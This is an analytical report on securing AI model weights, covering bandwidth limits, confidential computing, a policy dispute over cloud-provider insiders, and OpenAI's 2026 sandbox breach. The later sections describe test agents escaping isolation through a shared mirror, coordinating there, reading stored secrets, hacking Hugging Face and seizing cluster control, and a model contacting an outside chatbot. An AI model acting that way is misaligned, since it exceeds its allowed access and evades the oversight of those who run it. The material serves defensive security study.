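To prepare for a low limit, engineers mostly have to identify each flow of data out of the segment and decide whether the work needs it. Anthropic called its controls a "forcing function" for this task and said the results had already helped it detect and respond to attacks. The same inventory would show which work would stop if the company cut the connection completely.

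An intruder can use even a very slow connection to send commands to software inside the segment and receive short replies. An air gap would remove this channel, along with the remote access that staff rely on.

According to its archived goals, Anthropic planned to use an experimental research environment to simulate isolated networks with "green lines", which it described as limited remote connections. A network with such a line would be closer to a segment with a very short allowlist and a very low limit on outgoing data than to a strict air gap, so these two controls, which the companies already use, would still matter there.

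Anthropic also considered a pilot in which staff would use models only through an API, even for internal research and training, and never handle the raw weights. This would give researchers fewer reasons to copy weights between machines and make a large transfer stand out more. The company did not choose this pilot as one of the two projects it began in April 2026.

### What a limit cannot stop

A volume limit gives little protection to small secrets. A description of a training method may fit in a few pages, and a thief could send even 10 megabytes of source code in 80 seconds at one megabit per second. Passwords and encryption keys are also small, and a thief could use them to open files obtained elsewhere. An allowlist can still block these transfers if the thief has no permitted destination. In February 2026, Anthropic's candidates for its ambitious security projects included an attempt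 to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and protect them better, but the company did not select this project in April.

Thieves can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic considers such an attack successful if the thieves get at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and the transcripts produce a real improvement in abilities it considers high-risk, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If each transcript had 10,000 tokens at four bytes per token, they would total 400 megabytes, and they would leave as ordinary answers to customers. A limit designed to stop a terabyte file would not stop them, so Anthropic uses separate defenses, such as showing users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text.

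Limits on network traffic don't prevent physical theft. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data center through its internet connection or on a hard drive carried out of the door. A person who takes an hour to carry out a one-terabyte drive has moved data at an average of 2.2 gigabits per second, far faster than any of the strict limits above would allow. Data centers have to address this risk with guards, locked equipment and the destruction of old drives.

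A limit also protects only the copies behind it. If someone has moved a checkpoint to a less protected machine, a thief can take it from there at full speed. Some copies may be outside a developer's own segment for business reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, and served a version for national security work on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds. A limit around Anthropic's own storage does not protect a copy that runs on another company's machines, so the connections out of that company's data center need limits too.

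## Cloud providers and encryption of weights in use

A developer that rents computers from another company has to put readable weights on them. It can encrypt the files in storage and in transit, but a chip needs the actual numbers to multiply them. OpenAI made this point in May 2024, writing that weights must be decrypted and deployed to be useful. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but it is not yet mature enough for the size and speed of AI models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Pattern Labs, an AI security company, is now called Irregular.

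While a model runs, its weights are normally readable in a machine's memory, and the machine's owner may be able to read them. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving models confidentially, notes that a cloud company can examine the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that a customer rents from it.

### Who owns the machines

Google has the least exposure to this problem because it designs its own TPU chips and runs its own data centers. Some TPUs, however, run in other companies' buildings. Dina (2026) reported in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that by July 2026 Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, as a way of selling TPUs to other companies. This is not evidence that Google keeps Gemini's weights in those buildings.

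OpenAI ran its research systems on Microsoft's Azure in 2024 and has since been building data centers with partners through Stargate.

Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing capacity, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It has also signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

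Smaller companies also supply Anthropic with computing capacity. It agreed to a six-year, $35 billion deal with Lambda (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*). It will reportedly spend another $45 billion over six years at a campus that Nscale plans in West Virginia (Hsiao, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*). Each provider has its own buildings, technicians and administrators, so Anthropic has to trust each provider or find a way to protect its weights without that trust.

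Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. In the prospectus for its stock offering, Anthropic warned that they might put their own computing needs first and "gain insight" into how its business runs. The warning is about commercial information, not stolen weights. All three have invested heavily in Anthropic, so they would lose money if a theft damaged the company.

Anthropic plans to depend less on cloud providers through a program called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centers. Outside partners will still find the sites and power, manage the buildings, and lease the computers to Anthropic. This may give Anthropic more say over security, but other companies' staff will still work next to the machines.

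### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. He published the piece on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) then in force listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that the ASL-3 standard had to stop, and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

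Claude was available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so Habryka inferred that its weights were in many ordinary data centers. He thought a senior executive at one of the providers could give an espionage team virtually unlimited physical access to the machines, and that the team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine Anthropic did not know about. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings, or logs that the provider could not tamper with. He argued that a competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

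The first step is the best supported, because it comes directly from the policy. The last step depends on the hardware and on defenses that neither Anthropic nor its providers had described in detail. Habryka supported that step partly with a paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs on what a data center would need to protect weights from its operator. He noted that most of these requirements were not standard practice, and took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's providers did not fully meet them. A company can publish a design because it lacks the system or because it has started to build it, so the paper is weak evidence of what any particular data center had in place.

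Habryka did not expect the theft to happen. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three providers had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which executives went ahead with although they had less to gain. His complaint was that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, but he wrote that hosting Claude this way was not especially reckless.

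### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named. This is consistent with the policy, which required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

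Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the policy change of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the same change put the scenario out of scope. He doubted that the providers had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to support such a theft until AI was far more capable.

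Clinton's two answers are compatible, but together they commit Anthropic to less than the first one suggests. Anthropic can apply the same standard in every data center even if that standard excludes the provider's own staff.

### Who counts as an insider

The policy defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has access to "systems that process model weights", or can request it, but never defined "insider". Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. He said he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and they read it the same way. Karnofsky took it to include anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. RAND's 2024 report partly supports both readings. It gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which implies there are others,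 but almost everywhere else it mentions only employees.

Karnofsky also justified his reading on practical grounds, arguing that people with authorized access are hard to defend against wherever they work and that a company already has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. His main concern about models at this level was individuals or small groups of terrorists, rather than cloud companies.

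The two then disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading included 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data center technician has even without permission to open the files. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around and still did not know why Anthropic had worded the definition that way.

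That concession matters because each reading gives a different answer about a provider's technician or executive.

| Who is a sophisticated insider | Provider's staff who can reach the machines but have no permission to open the weights | Result for Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to systems that process weights | In scope, as outside attackers | Anthropic has to stop them |
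| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | Excluded | Anthropic keeps its promise, but the promise leaves out many people at its competitors |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorized access to the weights | In scope | Anthropic has to stop them |

Karnofsky himself takes the last reading, which leaves Anthropic with nearly the same duty as Habryka's does. Whether Anthropic met that duty depends on whether people without permission could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult for them, but said he was not personally confident.

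Habryka also conceded that Anthropic's interpretation was not wholly inconsistent, and that it was reasonable not to defend against major American competitors at this stage if the policy made this clear. He accepted that perhaps only tens of people at the providers had both a motive and an opportunity. He suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for large compute providers or, failing that, define "insider" or use a different word. Karnofsky said that he would push for a clarification in the next version, and that he had come to doubt that such a detailed policy was a good idea.

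Habryka's argument fits the text of the policy better. The policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that the protections should stop, and few readers would guess that a footnote about insiders exempted the teams with the easiest access. The dispute still applies under the 2026 policy, in which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

It is harder to establish what a provider's staff can do. One reply to Habryka cited Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software under Amazon's rented virtual machines. Amazon designed it so that no employee, however senior, has a way to read a customer's data, and a review by NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it, and that Anthropic's own paper shows how much more a data center would need.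 Nitro makes theft by a single administrator or technician much harder, but a review of the normal system does not rule out an attack by an executive who could order changes to the hardware itself.

### How confidential computing protects weights

Confidential computing is meant to let a company run a model on machines whose owner it does not trust. The hardware keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design with these steps:

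1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, and encrypts the data key with a second key held by a key management service. It can then keep the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The provider's machine starts an enclave. The hardware blocks all other software on the machine, even the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory, and turns off the debugging tools that could reveal what happens inside.
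3. The hardware computes hashes, which are short fingerprints, of the software in the enclave and signs a document that lists them. This is attestation. The document also contains a new public key, whose private counterpart stays in the enclave.
4. The key management service checks the signature and the fingerprints. If they match software the developer has approved, the service encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
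5. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

A thief who copies the files from storage cannot read them. If a dishonest administrator adds a few lines to the enclave's program to save an extra copy of the weights, the program's fingerprint changes and the service does not release the key.

The approved program handles decrypted weights, so a bug in it could leak them even when its attestation is valid. The paper recommends letting both the developer and the provider read the source code. Each can then build the program independently and check that the results are identical, which proves that nobody added anything between the source code and the finished program. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker could start one with a known flaw, let it obtain the key and then break into it.

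In most uses of confidential computing, data only has to reach the main processor, but model weights must also reach the AI chips that do most of the computation. In the strongest version, the AI chip has its own enclave and obtains the key itself, so the main processor only passes along data it cannot read. In another version, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the AI chip. If the chip has no such protection, the developer can attach it to the main processor's enclave, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted, and the paper calls this approach "not airtight".

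### Where to keep the key

Encryption only moves the problem if the provider can get the key. The paper compares three places for the key management service.

| Where the service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the provider's cloud, under the developer's account | Easiest to set up, and may already support attestation | The provider can reach it; so can a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account and edits the access rules |
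| On a machine the developer controls | The provider cannot change the rules | The developer has to build and protect the service, and the enclave has to reach it over an outside network |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

With the first arrangement, the executive in Habryka's scenario would not need to open a server, because the provider could bypass the rules of its own key service and decrypt the stored files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this breaks the assurance the system is supposed to give. They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring the third arrangement.

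For the riskiest models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an enclave has to load the weights. A thief's request for the key would then fail at any other time.

The developer also has to trust whoever made the hardware that signs the attestation. On Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, the signing key is burned in at the factory, according to 2026 slides by the cloud software company Nutanix, so a cloud company that only buys the chips should not be able to forge a signature. But Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, where the chip's maker is also the cloud provider or a direct competitor. Confidential computing would still protect the weights from most of that company's staff, but less so from a theft its leaders supported, because the company designs the hardware that is supposed to keep it out.

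### OpenAI's six proposals

OpenAI had asked for this kind of protection a year before Anthropic's paper. Its May 2024 post proposed six measures that it said would need research, investment and commitment:

1. **Trusted computing for AI chips.** Each chip would prove that it is genuine and unmodified. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip, and a developer could encrypt them so that only particular chips could read them.
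2. **Isolation of networks and tenants.** The most sensitive work would run offline. An attacker who broke into one customer's part of a cloud could not reach weights in another's, and the provider's engineers and technicians could not read them without permission, even if someone had stolen their passwords or recruited them.
3. **Physical and operational security for data centers.** Besides guards, constant monitoring, two-person rules and a ban on storage devices, OpenAI wanted research on remote "kill switches" that would cut off a data center or wipe its data after a break-in.
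4. **Audits designed for AI.** Providers would have to meet existing security standards and new ones written for AI systems, so that developers would not have to take their word for it.
5. **AI for defense.** Models would help security staff search through more records than people could read. OpenAI said it already used its models this way.
6. **Resilience, redundancy and research.** Developers should assume that any single measure can fail, build others behind it, and pay researchers to look for ways around all of them.

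The second measure covers much of what Habryka later asked of Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that controls must protect its work from the infrastructure provider as well as from outsiders who break into the provider. But it presented this as a goal for the industry and did not say that Azure met it.

OpenAI called confidential computing for AI chips "nascent" and wrote that its success was "far from given". Early versions were just reaching the market, and researchers had found flaws in the equivalent technology for ordinary processors.

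RAND's 2024 report also supported the first measure, but with stricter conditions. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. The enclave should resist physical attacks, the key should be created and stored inside it, and auditors should have examined and signed the code in advance. OpenAI's version would keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip, but did not specify where the key should be or who should audit the code. A provider could most easily defeat the encryption by getting the key or running code that no one else had audited.

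OpenAI's later statements only partly show what became of the proposals. *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, an undated statement by OpenAI about its partnerships with other governments, links to the 2024 post. It says that "hardware-backed security" and strong cryptography help protect its models, and that nobody gets access to them without OpenAI's direct approval. OpenAI had used nearly the same phrase about Stargate in 2025. The phrase could mean AI chips that decrypt weights internally, physical keys that staff use to log in, or chips that check a server's software when it starts. Neither statement specifies which.

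Progress on some of the other measures is easier to see. The encryption and building inspections in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework overlap with the second and third proposals. That encryption covers weights before they reach the chip, while the first proposal was about protecting them afterward.

### Google DeepMind's top level

The highest level in Google's May 2024 table also relied on confidential computing, with "dedicated hardware pods" for the most valuable models. A pod is a group of linked TPUs. If nothing else runs in the pod, an attacker cannot rent space there or take over a neighboring program to reach the model.

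The proposal is more ambitious than OpenAI's in that it covers training as well as serving. It is also easier for Google to carry out, because Google can change its chips, servers and buildings together, while OpenAI has to persuade its suppliers. Google has no outside cloud provider to guard against, so the main benefit would be protection from its own administrators and from attackers who have taken over their accounts.

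Private AI Compute shows that Google already has some of the technology, but Google has not said that it protects its most valuable weights in the same way.

### What is in use in 2026

The basic technology is widely available. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer confidential virtual machines run ordinary programs, and Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and the Chinese company Tencent offer them, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by MIRI, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Amazon's equivalent is Nitro.

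Extending the protection to AI chips took longer. According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a Stanford group built a prototype on Nvidia's H100 in May 2025 because no ready-made code covered the whole path from a user's laptop to the chip. Companies can now get much of this from suppliers. Google Cloud publishes software that encrypts a customer's prompt so that only an attested server can read it, and the AI developer Cohere offers a confidential service for running its models, described in its *Security Model*.

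Most of these products protect the user's data from the company that runs the model. Protecting the weights from the company that owns the machine is a separate task, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat it as needing its own design, but the two can share hardware. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, argues that once a developer has built a confidential service for its users, it can encrypt the weights so that they can be decrypted only inside the same protected area. A thief would then have to break the protections that guard users' conversations. The post gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

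The public evidence does not show that Anthropic already runs Claude this way. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* described Anthropic's publication as a "high-level design". During the dispute with Habryka, one commenter thought Claude's weights already ran in enclaves that received keys only as needed, while Habryka thought they were in normal data centers, where an executive could have them read out of memory. Clinton's statement that the clouds meet ASL-3 does not settle this, because ASL-3 does not require confidential computing.

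### The cost in speed and flexibility

Encrypting and checking data takes time. Nutanix puts the overhead on Nvidia's chips at 0–7% for steady use of a large model and 45–70% for what it calls "load-heavy" work, and advises companies to measure their own. Data must be encrypted on its way from the main processor to the AI chip, so a service that loads a model once and answers questions for days should slow down less than one that keeps moving large amounts of data between the two. On the main processor, AMD's version adds 2–8% overhead for ordinary work and up to 60% for some work that depends on the network.

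Even a slowdown at the lower figure, 7%, would be expensive for companies of this size. Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If confidential computing made every serving machine 7% slower, Anthropic would need about 7.5% more machines (1 ÷ 0.93) to produce the same number of answers, which would cost up to about $220 million in half a year. A 45% slowdown would require 82% more machines and cost up to $2.4 billion. These estimates are rough because Nutanix's figures are for Nvidia's chips and Anthropic uses several kinds.

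Anthropic's use of several kinds of chips is another difficulty. The company has spent years on software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which keeps costs down and reduces its dependence on any one supplier. A confidential system would have to work on all four, or Anthropic would have to keep its most sensitive models on the chips that support it and lose some of its freedom to move them.

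Large models also need many chips at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them, and the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Nutanix lists the direct links between chips as unprotected on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and calls this a "huge" gap for models that run on several chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their paper and treated the AI chip as a single device, so their design is incomplete for the models that most need protection.

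### Physical access

Physical attacks are the hardest for confidential computing to withstand, and they matter most in Habryka's scenario. An attacker who has the machine can work on it for as long as nobody interferes. In a cold boot attack, the attacker restarts the computer or removes its memory chips, then reads the data left in memory before it fades. Memory encryption defends against this because the attacker recovers only encrypted data. Attackers can also measure the power a chip uses or the signals it gives off while it handles a secret key, or open the chip and probe its circuits.

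The makers and sellers of these systems do not claim to stop every attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical access and cold boot attacks among the risks inherent in the hardware. Cohere tells its customers that someone with deep physical access could still use power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and invasive probing. It also warns about side channels, in which an attacker works out secrets from timing or other indirect traces, sometimes without touching the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make it uneconomic, rather than impossible, for a machine's owner to read the data inside. A thief may be willing to spend a great deal to steal weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

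The hardware still makes theft harder. A technician with the right software might otherwise copy weights from memory in an afternoon, but with the hardware in place the thief probably needs specialists, equipment and time alone with a server, which gives guards and cameras a better chance of noticing. This is why RAND and OpenAI both want physical security as well as encryption, though physical security helps less if the building's owner employs the guards and wants the theft to succeed.

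Encrypted weights are worth protecting too, because a thief can copy them and keep them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. This attack is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Weights lose value as better models appear, so the thief may have to decrypt them within a few years, but a model that can help build weapons would stay dangerous after it stopped being competitive.

### Weights on research machines

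Anthropic's paper covers only inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. Downing reported that most of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to research and development. The machines used for that work also hold weights, including those of unreleased models, and researchers need to change and examine these weights in ways that a fixed, approved program would not allow.

Under the paper's basic design, the weights exist in readable form until the developer has finished training and encrypts them for use. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the paper outlines two ways to protect the weights before then. The developer can tighten security on the training machines and destroy the readable copy as soon as it has encrypted the weights, or it can train the model inside an enclave from the start, so that even its own staff never have direct access to them. The paper leaves the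 design of such a training system to others. Researchers would have to do all their work through pre-approved programs, even debugging, which now often involves reading the weights directly.

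## The July 2026 breach of OpenAI's research environment and the redesign

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The models were looking for ways to pass a test, not for weights, but OpenAI had tried to contain them with separated machines, restricted connections and monitoring, which are also the main ways to keep weights inside a network. The incident is the most detailed public test of such controls against a skilled attacker already inside the network.

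### How OpenAI meant to contain the models

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The models worked as agents, planning their own steps and running commands on a computer. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public models have, to measure the most the tested models could do.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the intended design. Each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line and a browser. OpenAI controlled the container's network boundary separately, so a model that took over its container should still have been unable to open new connections. If a task needed more software, the container fetched it from a mirror, an internal copy of a public software library.

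Some workloads had no network tools, while others could read web pages through a central cache. The ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the incident, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.

Using a mirror is ordinary good practice. It lets the company guard one internet connection instead of the 1,000 it would have to guard if 1,000 containers downloaded software directly from public sites. But the mirror still needs that connection to fetch software it does not yet have.

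### From the first warnings to disclosure

The dates below come from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on the software mirror asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the mirror; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
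| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious scanning; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue |
| 5 July | After the mirror fails, staff discover that agents have had administrator control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt mirror |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
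| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate; the same day, agents gain administrator control of a research cluster |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its investigation to the Hugging Face breach and begins to contain it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

OpenAI's tools detected some of this activity weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but its staff did not recognize how serious it was. The team that noticed the agents' messages in late May had information that the leaders handling the July outage lacked. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

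Repairing the mirror one weakness at a time had limits. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its tests, but within about a day the agents had found another way to the internet through the same service.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow compared with the attack. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in a cloud service that stores secrets such as passwords and keys, then gained control of the cluster. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

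Slow detection is especially harmful when the target is a large file. About eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert of 19 July. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker could send about 1.2 terabytes in that time, though OpenAI has not reported such a transfer. A company that limits outgoing traffic therefore also has to know how quickly its staff will react.

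### Shared services as part of the boundary

OpenAI prohibited direct internet access, and on 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect. The agent then got out through the mirror, which it had permission to contact.

The mirror had therefore become part of the boundary. A machine's reach includes every service it can contact and everything those services can contact on its behalf. A network diagram may correctly show no direct connection between a container and the internet, even though the container could reach the internet through one weak service.

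Many other services can create the same problem in a segment that holds weights. Its machines may need to download software, send logs to a central system, check logins or copy results to shared storage. If one of these services also has internet access, an attacker who takes it over can use its connection. The allowlist OpenAI described in 2024 covered internet destinations. A list of the internal services that sensitive machines share with others would reveal just as much about their isolation.

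The mirror also weakened the separation between runs. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but many runs could write to the mirror, and the agents used it as a message board. They shared discoveries and credentials, so a stuck agent could continue from where another had stopped. OpenAI eventually disabled 311 storage areas on the mirror that agents had used to communicate. If a weights segment shared a service with an ordinary, less restricted research network, data could leave the segment in the same way.

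The agents found previously unreported flaws, worked for days, and pooled their efforts across many runs. Most criminal groups could not have done this in 2024, when OpenAI published its earlier design. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. RAND classifies attacks partly by how many people and months the attacker can spend, and a group with capable agents may need fewer of both.

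### What OpenAI reported about the weights

The sandbox runs the agent's commands, while the model normally runs on other machines. To copy the model's weights, an agent that escaped the sandbox would still have to get into those machines or the storage they use.

In its public accounts of the incident, OpenAI described what it did with the affected models' weights afterward:

- By 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models that drove the attack, and had "locked down" the weights.
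- On 28 July, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it.
- On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had found later and which had received little use.
- By 26 August, it had moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and begun rekeying them. Rekeying normally means encrypting files under new keys so that the old ones no longer open them.

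OpenAI did not say whether the agents could reach, tried to reach, or copied any weights. It wrote that the incident did not affect customer data or the function and availability of its products, but that statement does not mention weights. It also did not say whether the 956 secrets included a key to any weights. Rekeying would make sense if OpenAI suspected that a key had leaked, but it is also a normal precaution after an intruder has read stored secrets. Restricted storage also serves to keep researchers from running a model that has behaved dangerously. The published facts therefore do not show that someone stole weights or that the weights were safe throughout.

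The checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July is more informative, because it took the company six more days to find even though the copy was in use and outside experts were helping with an urgent search. A checkpoint that nobody is running would presumably be harder to find. Rules about where staff may store weights are useful only if the company can also find every copy.

### The new environment

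OpenAI's first measures, on 20 July, were to block all outgoing traffic from the research environment, require every workload to run inside a small virtual machine, and block access to the mirror, which it later removed. It then began a redesign that assumes an attacker will take over some part of the system.

Under the new design, high-risk workloads have no internet access, directly or through another service. They may use a cached copy of internet content for particular tasks. Other research workloads may fetch live content through such a service only if OpenAI approves each case. Additional controls are meant to prevent a workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI needed these controls because, on 19 July, agents created new entry points that may have exposed a small part of its infrastructure to the internet.

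OpenAI now requires model-written and other untrusted code to run in virtual machines, each with its own kernel. In 2024, it used an extra kernel only for some higher-risk tasks. Two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, limit what the code can reach.

The second layer helps only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each layer. The chance of getting past both is one in a hundred if the layers fail independently, but it may be close to one in ten if both depend on the same vulnerable service. OpenAI therefore also set out to isolate, restrict or replace its shared services and to reduce standing privileges.

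OpenAI also reported systems that monitor approved connections for theft and unusual volumes of data. These are a useful addition to its 2024 allowlist, but they depend on a person or program cutting the connection in time, whereas Anthropic's bandwidth controls slow the thief down.

The technical report lists most of the redesign under "Changes made" headings, but many of the sentences there describe unfinished work. The table separates completed work from unfinished work as of late August.

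| Area | Reported as in force | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | Ban on internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from the cached service | Narrowing or removing access across the research clusters |
| Code execution | Virtual machines for high-risk and untrusted code | Moving paused workloads to the new environment |
| Shared services | Removal of the software mirror from the affected environment | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain |
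| Detection | Checks for intrusion, theft and unusual volume on approved connections | More sensors on individual machines and a common standard of monitoring |
| Attack tests | First assessments by security staff | Continuous tests by AI agents |
| Emergency stops | Power for on-call staff to end an experiment | Tools to halt all runs of one type across the company |
| Affected models' weights | Restricted storage | Rekeying |

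OpenAI also expanded a system that reads its models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It calculated that this system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used the same incident to improve its monitoring methods. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

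### The cost of the changes

The redesign slowed OpenAI's research. On 18 August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens behavior that earns high scores. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. It adds less than 20% to OpenAI's total computing because the system does not cover everything.

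OpenAI introduced the new safeguards partly because of the breach and partly because it was preparing Astra, a model that it thought might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra was not involved in the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

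The pause was also an early test of OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra but continued the work that met its new requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold, judged OpenAI's safeguards sufficient for release, and announced that the large training run had restarted on 28 August. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

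As part of its work on Astra, OpenAI was hardening its storage of the model's weights in early August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. In September, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) listed stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among the protections for the model. OpenAI had already reported in May that it encrypted unreleased weights, so the checkpoint encryption may be an additional layer or the same practice.

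### Changes since August

The August measures did not close every route. On 20 September, a research model that was practicing web searches during training got around its network limits and contacted an outside chatbot, according to 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's later changes. The model had run into difficulty with an ordinary task, as the agents had in May, and nobody had asked it to test the defenses.

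OpenAI then cut off live internet access during the training of its most capable models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the change on 23 October and linked it to the series of incidents. Models now practice browsing and searching on an offline set of web pages. This is stricter than the August design, which still let some workloads fetch live pages in approved cases.

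The company also had its strongest models attack the new environment, using several hundred billion tokens. The agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the October post in which OpenAI announced the changes. In other tests, agents in separate virtual machines exchanged information through shared hardware. The researchers had usually told the agents what kind of channel to look for or how to encode a message, so these results don't show what the models would do unprompted.

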